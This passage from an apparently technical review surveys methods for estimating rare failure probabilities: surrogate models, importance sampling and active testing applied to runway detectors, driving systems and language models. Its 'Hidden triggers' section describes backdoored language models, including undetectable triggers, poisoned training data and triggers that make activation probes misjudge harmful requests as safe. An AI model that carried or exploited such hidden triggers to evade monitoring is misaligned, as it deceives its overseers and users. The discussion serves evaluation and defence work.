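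Other engineers have used support vector machines, classifiers that learn a boundary from labels alone. In one version that Moustapha and colleagues describe, the next run is done at the point on the predicted boundary furthest from all earlier runs. A classifier still needs at least one example of failure before it can learn a boundary.

### Scattered failures

The number of failure regions in a language model depends on how the tester defines failure. Few of the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues tested led to a failure under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, most of them led to at least one failure on some models, and 99.5% did on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. For such a model, almost every request in this set can produce a failure, and the surrogate has to learn how h varies across the set.

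If the failures do form separate regions, their number matters a lot. One of the hardest problems in Moustapha and colleagues' benchmark had only four such regions. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) notes that most active-learning methods assume a single performance function, and that some newer ones fit a separate surrogate to each way a system can fail. A tester could fit one surrogate for each type of harm or known jailbreak.

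AK-MCS needed 126 runs for the four-branch function, or about 30 per branch. At that rate, 1,000 separate regions would take about 30,000 runs, even if each were as simple as a branch of that function. The surrogate would still not learn regions that nobody thought to look for, which creates the same risk of underestimation as in Yeh's experiments.

### Hidden triggers

The most difficult case is a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the tester draws tokens uniformly, the chance that a given stretch of 10 tokens matches it is

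(1/50,000)^10 ≈ 10^(−47)

If the model responds normally to everything except the trigger, its replies to nearby inputs don't reveal the trigger, so no surrogate can find it from them. Suppose we compare the model with one that is identical except that it has no backdoor. Unless a test includes the trigger, both models give the same greedy replies, so any method produces the same estimate for both. But if attackers put the trigger in one message in 1,000, the backdoored model's failure probability is at least 0.001, while the other model's could be zero.

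*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a formal version of this worst case. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a normal one using queries alone. The paper constructs backdoors that meet this definition, and others that remain undetectable even to someone with a complete description of the model.

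Attackers more often install backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and those triggers tend to be less exact. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such models as behaving normally under almost all conditions, but also reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can still activate the backdoor at high rates. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports a graded response to variations of the trigger "James Bond". Changing "James" to "Jim" or "Bond" to "Bind" made the attack less successful but did not stop it, while reversing the two words weakened it substantially.

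A graded response would make the search much easier. If each correct token in the 10-token trigger raised the score, a tester could find the tokens one position at a time, in at most 500,000 runs.

Not all triggers give such hints. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers. A model trained on the first, which cited an RFC (a type of internet standards document), also responded to related citations. A model trained on the second responded only to close variants of it. A set of test prompts that would have caught the first backdoor would almost always have missed the second.

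Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with full access to the model and enough labelled examples can learn the rule behind a trigger if that rule entered training only through the labels of poisoned data. The training process must have learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat that process. But Kaneko acknowledges that access to the model does not supply the examples, and an attacker can make triggers rare enough that defenders struggle to find any.

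A model's activations may reveal a nearby trigger even when its replies do not. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models differed. One suspect model had a backdoor that was triggered when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that came close without triggering it scored 3.7 above.

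A difference of this kind could serve as a graded score for a surrogate. But the signal from near misses varied widely, from about 33 standard deviations for one backdoor to 0.5 for another. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

### Separation inside the model

Other studies have found that harmful and harmless cases separate clearly in a model's activations, which is the best evidence that a surrogate could learn a boundary there. Wang and colleagues fed each reply to a judge model, Llama-Guard, and averaged the activations in its last layer, which gave 4,096 numbers per reply. After compressing these to 64, they could rank replies usefully by their position along the single direction in which the data varied most, which they found without jailbreak labels. However, these are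 the judge's activations, computed from finished replies, so using them doesn't reduce the number of times the target model must be run.

A surrogate saves runs only if its features are available before the model replies. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely prevented the change of language. This matters less for a surrogate, which only has to predict the failure, than for someone trying to remove the backdoor. However, a feature that correlates with the failure without causing it may stop predicting it when the inputs change.

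*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar results for linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. In models with planted backdoors, probes gave a triggered case a higher score than a normal one more than 99% of the time. According to the paper, this may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

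Even a probe this good could not estimate a rare failure probability by itself. Suppose it flags 99% of failing inputs and 1% of safe ones, and the true failure probability is one in a million. The fraction of inputs flagged would be about 0.01, 10,000 times the true probability. The probe would be much more useful for choosing which inputs to run, like the classifier of risky conversations described earlier. A tester who ran only the flagged inputs would need about a hundredth as many runs as direct sampling and would miss 1% of the failures.

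That saving depends on the probe detecting the failures that matter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moves its activations close to those of harmless requests. A probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests could therefore mark the triggered ones as safe, and the tester would rarely run them.

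## How well have these methods worked on vision and driving systems?

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already estimating failure probabilities for neural networks that recognised images or controlled vehicles. These systems are more like an engineer's beam than language models are, because a few numbers can describe the conditions they face. For example, two numbers can describe an aircraft's approach to a runway, and a flight simulator can turn them into the picture that the aircraft's camera would take.

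### A runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images while an autonomous cargo aircraft comes in to land. The network fails when it misses the runway, so each test returns only yes or no. A Gaussian process predicts unbounded numbers, so the researchers move each result slightly inside the range from 0 to 1 and convert it with z = log(y/(1 − y)). The surrogate predicts z for untested inputs. Apart from a scaling factor, its predicted probability of failure is then

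f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This starts at 50% everywhere, and the predicted failure boundary is where f = 0.5. Each round runs three tests:

- Exploration: the input with the highest standard deviation σ(x), weighted by how likely the input is.
- Boundary refinement: the input with the highest f(1 − f) + 0.1σ, weighted in the same way. The product f(1 − f) is largest on the predicted boundary.
- Failure sampling: a random draw from the input distribution, restricted to inputs that the surrogate expects to fail.

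The weighting fades with each round, so early tests concentrate on likely conditions and later ones spread over the whole range. At the end, the surrogate classifies a grid of 250,000 inputs, and the estimate is the share of the grid's total probability that belongs to inputs classified as failures. As in AK-MCS, any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate.

For the runway detector, the inputs were the angle of descent (normally distributed around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5) and the distance to the runway (up to four nautical miles, with shorter distances more likely). The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. Direct sampling of 999 images would have produced about six misses, giving a relative error of about 41%. Reducing that error to 10% by direct sampling would have taken about 17,000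 images. The estimate settled after just over 400 images, but the researchers had no true value to compare it with.

The evidence for accuracy comes from three artificial problems with two inputs each. With 999 runs, the method's error was below 1% on all three. Fitting the same Gaussian process to random or evenly spread inputs instead gave errors of 17% to 58% on two of the problems. The researchers also tested each rule separately on a problem with two square failure regions, using 90 runs. Exploration accounted for most of the accuracy on this problem. It gave an error of 4.4% on its own, compared with 3.6% for all three rules together and 94% for boundary refinement alone.

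Searching the whole range of allowed inputs worked because the failures were easy to find that way. In one artificial problem, which imitates the shape of the runway detector's failure region, direct sampling found no failures in about 250,000 draws, but about a third of inputs spread uniformly over the allowed range failed. The failures were rare only because the conditions that caused them were rare, and a tester with a simulator can set up those conditions. The method would work much less well if the failure region were tiny even within the allowed range.

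The team was using the method to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the aircraft. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the assumed distributions of angle and distance, which they would prefer to learn from flight records. They also suggest flying some of the safer test conditions to check the simulator against reality.

### Small changes to an image

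An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a slight change to its pixels. Formal verification checks whether any such change exists. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead estimated the share of small changes that make the network mislabel the image. The input distribution is uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The performance function is again a logit margin, the original label's logit minus the highest of the others. The researchers used multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, without a surrogate.

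The first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had listed 500 safety properties for it, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of all 172, while direct sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion samples per property. Both methods correctly estimated a zero probability of violation for the other 328. Splitting typically took about three seconds per property and direct sampling about three minutes.

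The method finished in three seconds only because the network is tiny. It used 10,000 inputs and moved each one 1,000 times per level, which takes ten million evaluations per level. Estimating a probability of 10^(−10) takes about ten levels, or roughly 100 million evaluations. At one second per evaluation, that would take about three years on one machine.

Thousands of input dimensions caused less difficulty. Webb and colleagues tested a photograph classifier with about two million parameters, and splitting agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while five million direct samples took about an hour. Photographs required more moves per level than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many inputs. Wang and colleagues later used handwritten digits for the first test of *SCARCE*, comparing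 its estimates with those from a million random changes to each image.

The share of harmful changes can provide more information than a yes-or-no verdict. When the researchers trained a digit classifier to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1, its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to get worse after about 20 rounds of training. But some of their estimates are as low as about 10^(−109), far too small to confirm by direct sampling. Each estimate also covers only random changes to one image, so it isn't the error rate of a camera in use. The researchers acknowledge that the share matters less if an attacker is searching for the nearest change that works.

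### Crashes on a simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on two kilometres of a California highway. The system under test drove one car, and neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five to imitate human drivers. Each input specified the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 network weights that determined how the other five drove. The score was the shortest time to collision during the drive.

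They used importance sampling and found a proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method. It simulates a batch of drives, keeps those with the lowest scores (the lowest 1% in the main experiments), shifts the proposal towards them and repeats. The graded score lets it make progress before any drive has ended in a crash. These are the results at the strictest threshold, 0.14 seconds, for a driving system that uses laser range measurements:

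| Method | Drives used for the estimate | Dangerous drives per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Direct sampling | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over direct sampling, but that figure excludes the drives used to learn the proposal. In this experiment, learning took 500,000 drives (100 rounds of 5,000). Direct sampling with all 600,000 drives used for learning and estimation would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, lower than importance sampling's 8.9. The method did better on a second system, which drives from camera images. Learning took only 20,000 drives, and the estimate from another 50,000 had a standard error of 18 per million at the strictest threshold, compared with 46 for direct sampling.

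The choice of score also affected which dangers the method found. The score was the time to collision measured from the centre of the car, which is lower for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions, so the most extreme events included many sideswipes.

Two years later, largely the same team added a Gaussian process surrogate in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), which compared two racing agents whose only input is the pixels of a video game. Twenty-four numbers determine the track. Both agents average a score of about 900, and a score of 150 or less counts as a failure. Like subset simulation, the method moves from ordinary tracks to ones that cause failures through intermediate distributions, but it makes high-scoring tracks gradually less likely instead of rejecting them outright. The surrogate estimates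 the direction in which the score falls fastest, and this estimate guides the Markov chains' moves. The simulator still supplies the scores, so a poor surrogate should slow the search without distorting the estimated failure probability.

With the same number of simulations, the variance of the estimated failure rate was about five times lower than with direct sampling for one agent and eight times lower for the other. Ordinary multilevel splitting was barely better than direct sampling. The agent with the slightly higher average score failed more often, about 25 times per million races compared with about 9.5 for the other, so average score did not indicate which agent was safer. These reference failure rates are rough, because they come from two million direct simulations per agent, which would contain only about 50 and 19 failures.

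### Learning from weaker agents

A tester without a graded score may still have records of failures by earlier versions of the same system. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used such records in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* to test two agents trained by trial and error. One failed if its simulated car hit a wall, and the other failed if its simulated humanoid fell over. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Learning to predict its falls from its own behaviour would have taken far more episodes than training the agent.

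Agents from earlier in training fell much more often. The researchers trained a neural network on those failures to predict h(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x, and used the predictions to build a proposal distribution. Because the outcome from a given start is partly random, the best proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x)√h(x)

The square root keeps the tests from concentrating too heavily on the most dangerous starts. A start with a 1% chance of failure gets a tenth of the emphasis of one that always fails, instead of a hundredth.

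| Task | Direct sampling (episodes) | With the failure predictor (episodes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate P within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate P within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates fell within a factor of 3 in 95% of repetitions. Estimation gained much less than search because it has to cover all the ways an agent can fail, whereas a search can stop at the easiest one.

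The method depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. An agent that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples of difficult starts. The predictor only has to get the relative difficulty of the starts about right. It can be badly wrong about how weak the final agent is, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged.

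Training can break this relationship by removing some failures and leaving others. When Uesato and colleagues reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, one humanoid agent passed them all but still fell when started from others. To guard against a poor predictor, they suggest also running direct sampling, which at most doubles the computation. This helps only when failures are common enough for direct sampling to find several. A failure that requires an ability the weaker versions lacked would not appear in their records.

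### Later work on driving

The methods described so far choose the conditions at the start of a run. In a long drive, disturbances can arrive at every step, and the importance weight is a product over all the steps. If a proposal makes each of 100 disturbances 10% more likely, the weight falls to about 0.00007. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore trains a neural network to choose disturbances according to the system's current state. On an inverted pendulum, the network learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning. The method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on four simulated systems.

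The most ambitious recent estimate is for a complete driving system, the open-source software Autoware.Universe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in a simulated town. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres more often than human drivers do, then reweighted the results to correct for this. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also showed that the software stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

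Before testing the software, the researchers checked that the simulated human drivers crashed at a realistic rate. The drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Most input distributions are not validated this well, though the check doesn't show how people would react to an automated car. Autoware's crashes were also not rare. Direct sampling would have found about 100 of them in 33,000 simulated miles, whereas finding that many for a system as safe as a human driver would take about 33 million. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for a system that drives well.

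Much other work looks for dangerous situations without estimating how often they occur. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to measures such as time to collision and uses it to find critical scenarios. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 papers on driving systems trained end to end, of which 16 generate critical scenarios. Only one paper addresses how to argue that testing is complete. Staff at the car maker that the researchers worked with had rated that question as one of their two most important. The company already uses subset simulation and Markov chain methods, and its staff named the large number of scenario variables as the main limitation.

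### Why these cases were tractable

All these probability estimates relied on a stated input distribution and a way to run the system on any chosen input, usually a simulator. It also helped to have a small number of named parameters and a graded margin, though either could partly compensate for the lack of the other. The runway detector had no margin, but 999 images were enough to cover its two-dimensional input range. The photograph classifier had thousands of input values, but its logits showed whether each small change brought it closer to an error, and it could be run millions of times. The humanoid gave only yes-or-no results, so the missing information came from weaker agents.

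For the systems that took more than a fraction of a second to run, researchers used one million to twenty million direct simulations to confirm the estimates, but only for probabilities down to about one in 100,000. The evidence that these methods work for lower probabilities comes from much smaller networks and from problems with known answers.

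## Have surrogates made it cheaper to measure failure rates of language models?

Uesato and colleagues used failures by weaker versions of an agent to predict where the final version would fail. Developers of language models have similar data, because many models have answered the same published test questions. If most earlier models failed on a question, a new model is more likely to fail on it too. A surrogate that starts with these earlier results can sometimes estimate a new model's failure rate from a handful of questions, but so far only for fairly common failures.

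### A surrogate that starts with other models' results

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest relative of AK-MCS for language models. It fits a Gaussian process to the target model's score on each question, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. AK-MCS normally starts from a constant average and a kernel based on the distance between inputs, whereas ProEval takes its starting average and kernel from a table of results from earlier models, called source models. Its first prediction for a question is the share of source models that failed on it. The covariance between two questions is their covariance across the source models, so it is positive if the same models tend to fail on both. This avoids having to measure the distance between two sentences.

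Suppose four source models have answered four questions, and the tester runs the target model on question A only. Ignoring noise, the Gaussian process formulas give these predictions:

| Question | Source models that failed | Prediction before any run | If the target fails A | If the target passes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
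| D | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The estimated failure rate is the surrogate's average prediction over all the questions, including those that the target model never answered. Any error in the surrogate therefore carries over into the estimate, as in AK-MCS.

At each step, ProEval picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty of this average. In the example, it would pick A or B, since the answer to either one also determines the answer to the other. This is a simple kind of stepwise uncertainty reduction. The variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the outputs, so the tester can choose all the questions in advance and run them in parallel.

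Huang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the source models and the target model are all random draws from the same Gaussian process. Their bound on the error is useful only when there are more source models than test questions, but their experiments had at most 15 source models and at least 700 questions. They suggest that a developer could have enough source models by counting every version of a model saved during training.

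### Searching for failures

ProEval has another selection rule for finding failures. It considers only questions where μ(x) + βσ(x) is at least some threshold λ, and picks the one with the largest variance. If the tester sets β to 0, the rule considers only questions where the surrogate predicts failure. A larger β also includes questions where its prediction is less certain.

The U criterion instead picks the question whose predicted side of the boundary is most in doubt. With a threshold of 0.5, U is |μ − 0.5|/σ, and the rules can disagree about all of these questions:

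| Predicted score μ | Standard deviation σ | U | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | AK-MCS |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | ProEval with β = 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | ProEval with β = 1 |

AK-MCS is designed to locate the failure boundary accurately, and ProEval's rule is designed to find many different failures. Both can miss a failure region that the surrogate has confidently classified as safe.

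The rule does find failures quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions the rule chose from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, and 17% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. ProEval can also have another language model write new questions that resemble the likely failures. GPT-5, a stronger model, failed 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style questions written this way and 5.1% of those written without guidance. As with red teaming, these percentages aren't failure probabilities.

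### How few questions were enough

The main experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 questions each. Five test maths, reasoning or legal knowledge. The other four concern safety. They ask the model to judge whether content is harmful, and disagreeing with human raters counts as a failure. None of the nine measures how often a model itself produces harmful output.

The researchers first let each method use 1% of a benchmark, which is 7 to 20 questions. These are the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points:

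| Benchmark | Random sampling | ProEval with other models' results | ProEval with no results for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| ToxicChat (safety) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jigsaw (safety) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
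| DICES (safety) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |
| DIVE (safety of images) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

When given other models' results, ProEval beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. On the four where the researchers counted how many questions it took to get within one percentage point of the true rate, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer than the alternatives, and often only one or two. An estimate based on one or two answers comes almost entirely from the other models' results. A tester also can't tell when the error has fallen to one point, because that requires knowing the true rate.

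When no model has answered a benchmark's questions before, ProEval can use only the text of the questions. It turns each question into an embedding and assumes that similar questions get similar scores. This version beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks and did much worse on StrategyQA and DICES.

### When the earlier models are different

The source models also have to resemble the target. On GSM8K, a badly chosen pair of source models made the error up to 100 times larger than a well-chosen pair. ProEval therefore groups models by which questions they fail on other benchmarks, uses only source models from the target's group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. When the target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that fell outside the main group, ProEval did worse than random sampling on four of the seven benchmarks that model could be tested on.

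In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found the same weakness in other methods. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's benchmark score from at most 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. When the source and target models came from the same pool, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 for random sampling. They then used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what a developer with a new model has to do. The same method's error rose to 12.8 points, compared with 4.6 for random sampling.

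Only one method still beat random sampling on average, with an error of 4.0 points. It uses the target model's real answers to correct the bias in its predictions, much as surrogate-guided importance sampling does. Even with similar models, no method beat random sampling that used twice as many questions.

ProEval also treats scores of 0 and 1 as if they were normally distributed, so it can predict a score of −0.1. This weakness matters more when failures are rare. An average prediction that is wrong by 0.001 hardly matters if the model fails 10% of the time, but the error is a thousand times the failure probability if the model fails once in a million. A Gaussian process classifier avoids predictions like −0.1 by predicting a probability, but it has to be computed approximately. When Huang and colleagues tried one, its error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 6.2 for random sampling,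 and 5.2 points on SVAMP, compared with 6.5. They say that classifiers need more work before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

### Active testing

A tester can avoid relying on the surrogate's predictions by using them only to decide which items to test. This approach, active testing, starts with a pool of N items and a budget for labelling M of them, where a label is the correct answer or a grade. At step m the tester draws an item at random, giving a higher chance q to items on which the surrogate expects a larger error. A weight then corrects for the uneven chances:

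v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

There are N − m + 1 items left at that step. If each has the same chance of being picked, every weight is 1. An item with twice that chance gets a weight of about a half if M is much smaller than N. If the tester labels the whole pool, the weights are all 1 because there is no sampling bias to correct. The average of the weighted errors is unbiased even when the surrogate is poor, though a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier.

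Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after every label, which took too much computation for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model that they never retrained. They put a few labelled examples in its prompt and ran it once on each item in the pool. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target. For example, Llama 2 7B worked well for testing Llama 2 70B. The surrogate could also choose the items by itself, so the target only had to run on the chosen ones.

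Across four text-classification tasks, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match that reduction. This saving is far smaller than ProEval's best, but active testing doesn't need results from earlier models.

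The method did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target on a set of film reviews, because many of the reviews were wrongly labelled. Of the 45 reviews with the largest errors, 75% had the wrong label, and the problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed reviews with large errors. A search for rare harmful outputs would have a similar problem if the judge wrongly flagged safe replies more often than the model failed, because a surrogate trained on the judge's verdicts would mostly learn its mistakes.

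Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single experiment by resampling the labelled items many times and measuring how much the result varies. This worked fairly well in their tests, but it would be useless for a yes-or-no failure that hadn't yet occurred among the labelled items, because every resample would also contain no failures and the estimated error would be zero.

The savings are smaller for models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that adapted versions of the weighted method did no better than random sampling. The surrogate was often confident where the target was not, and the rare items it had given a low chance of being sampled received very large weights. Their alternative has a smaller model answer each question ten times and groups the questions by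 how much its answers vary. It then labels somewhat more questions from the groups with more variation, which saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

The grouping avoids extreme weights because it stays close to random sampling. Under the allocation formula, a question in the most uncertain group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be sampled as one in the most certain group. Finding a one-in-a-million failure would require favouring risky inputs far more strongly.

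*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) separates estimating failure rates from searching for failures that a first round of tests missed. It uses its extra runs to repeat prompts that the model has already answered once or a few times. This may reveal failures that depend on chance in the model's output, but it doesn't test prompts outside the original set.

### The search for "five nines"

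The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to the failure probabilities that matter for safety. Its title refers to 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers wrote nine templates based on GSM8K, each with about 100,000 equally likely versions. In one, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has from the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of those that are blue. The model answers each version several times, and it fails if the majority answer is wrong or there is a tie.

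When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attempted the juggling problems at low reasoning effort, 82% of its failures were on problems whose second fraction was 2/7. Those make up about 3% of the problems, because 2/7 is one of 31 possible fractions. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

Kim and colleagues used this pattern to make failures more frequent. Their proposal distribution learned which values were risky, so it played a similar role to a surrogate, and they used no separate one. They fitted the proposal with the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used for simulated driving. The maths problems have no graded score, so in each of ten rounds Kim and colleagues drew a batch and kept only the problems on which the model failed. They then moved each value's probability a tenth of the way towards its frequency among these failures, corrected for the current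 proposal. Finally, they mixed in 10% to 50% of the original distribution.

Importance sampling from the final proposal gives the failure probability. The saving compares the number of problems needed with the number that direct sampling would need for an equally narrow confidence interval, and it includes the problems used for learning. These are some of the results with 10% of the original distribution mixed in:

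| Model and template | Answers per problem | Failure probability | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.0087 | 1.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.00095 | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 0.026 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish | 4 | 0.0015 | 3.7 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish | 16 | 0.00061 | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, fish | 24 | 0.00017 | 3.6 times |

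The 156-fold saving was exceptional. With the largest number of answers per problem, the median saving was about 4.6-fold across all model-template pairs that produced failures. More answers usually increased the saving because voting removes random slips and leaves the model's consistent mistakes. But voting also changes the quantity being estimated, so a failure probability of 0.00095 for the majority of 16 answers is of little use for estimating the failure rate for a user who asks once.

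The researchers also tried many batch sizes and reported the largest savings, so a tester who has to choose the batch size in advance may save less.

The lowest estimated failure rate was 0.00017, which is 17 times the five-nines target of 0.00001. With eight answers per problem, ten of the 27 pairs of model and template produced no failures, so there were no failures to fit the proposal to. For these pairs, Kim and colleagues give only an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. That is the 99% bound for a million tests without a failure, but they drew the tests from stored answers to about 100,000 problems. With 100,000 fresh tests and no failures, the bound would be ten times higher.

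The same difficulty would arise in any search for a rarer failure. The largest setting uses ten rounds of 100,000 problems. If the failure probability were one in a million, there would be a 37% chance that none of those million problems produced a failure. The proposal would then never change, and the procedure would amount to direct sampling.

### Absolute and relative error

Kim and colleagues report relative error, which is the error divided by the true failure probability. Most benchmark studies report absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), for example, predicts the scores of 27 newly released models to within 4.83 points, given five real scores for each model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) also evaluates its methods by mean absolute error. Absolute error makes sense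 for comparing a model that scores 70% with one that scores 80%.

For rare failures, the two measures give opposite impressions of how hard the problem is. This table shows how many direct samples each kind of accuracy requires:

| True failure probability | Samples for an absolute error of 1 percentage point | Samples for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 |
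| 1% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | Less than 1 | 100 million |

ProEval's saving of 8 to 65 times can't be applied to the 100 million samples in the last row, because ProEval achieved it on the much easier task of estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point. If a model fails once in a million times, a tester can get that close by reporting zero without running the model. An estimate of 1% would also be within one point, though it is 10,000 times too high.

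Absolute error can be uninformative even when failures are fairly common. When Huang and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, random sampling had an error of exactly 2.9 points in all five repetitions. Presumably none of the 13 questions in any sample produced a failure, so every estimate was zero and the true rate was 2.9%. The version of ProEval that used other models' results had an error of 3.1 points, slightly worse than guessing zero. The version that used the text of the questions had an error of only 0.2 points.

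### Failures that no earlier model has shown

A more serious problem arises with questions that no source model failed, such as D in the first example. D's predicted score is zero, and because its score never varied, its variance and its covariance with every other question are also zero, so no result on another question can change the prediction. ProEval would never choose D, because running it would not reduce the surrogate's uncertainty. Even if the tester ran D and the target model failed, the estimate would stay the same, because the formulas would attribute the failure to noise.

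Inputs that trigger a new kind of catastrophic behaviour would look like D in the records of every earlier model. The version of ProEval that uses question text would leave some uncertainty about whether D was safe, but it could predict a failure only if D resembled questions that earlier models had failed. Active testing could still find the failure by sometimes testing inputs that the surrogate predicts are safe, but without useful predictions from the surrogate, this would take at least as many runs as direct sampling.

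Developers could build the missing record of failures by testing early or deliberately unsafe versions of the model, as Uesato and colleagues did with weaker agents. But they would need some failures by the final model to check that it fails on prompts similar to those that make the other versions fail.

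## Can gradients and internal activations reveal rare outputs?

Importance sampling can't estimate the probability of a failure until it finds an input that triggers that failure. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is looking for ways to make the estimate without such an input. Its methods use the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs, so they require full access to the model.

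### The case for estimating without a failing input

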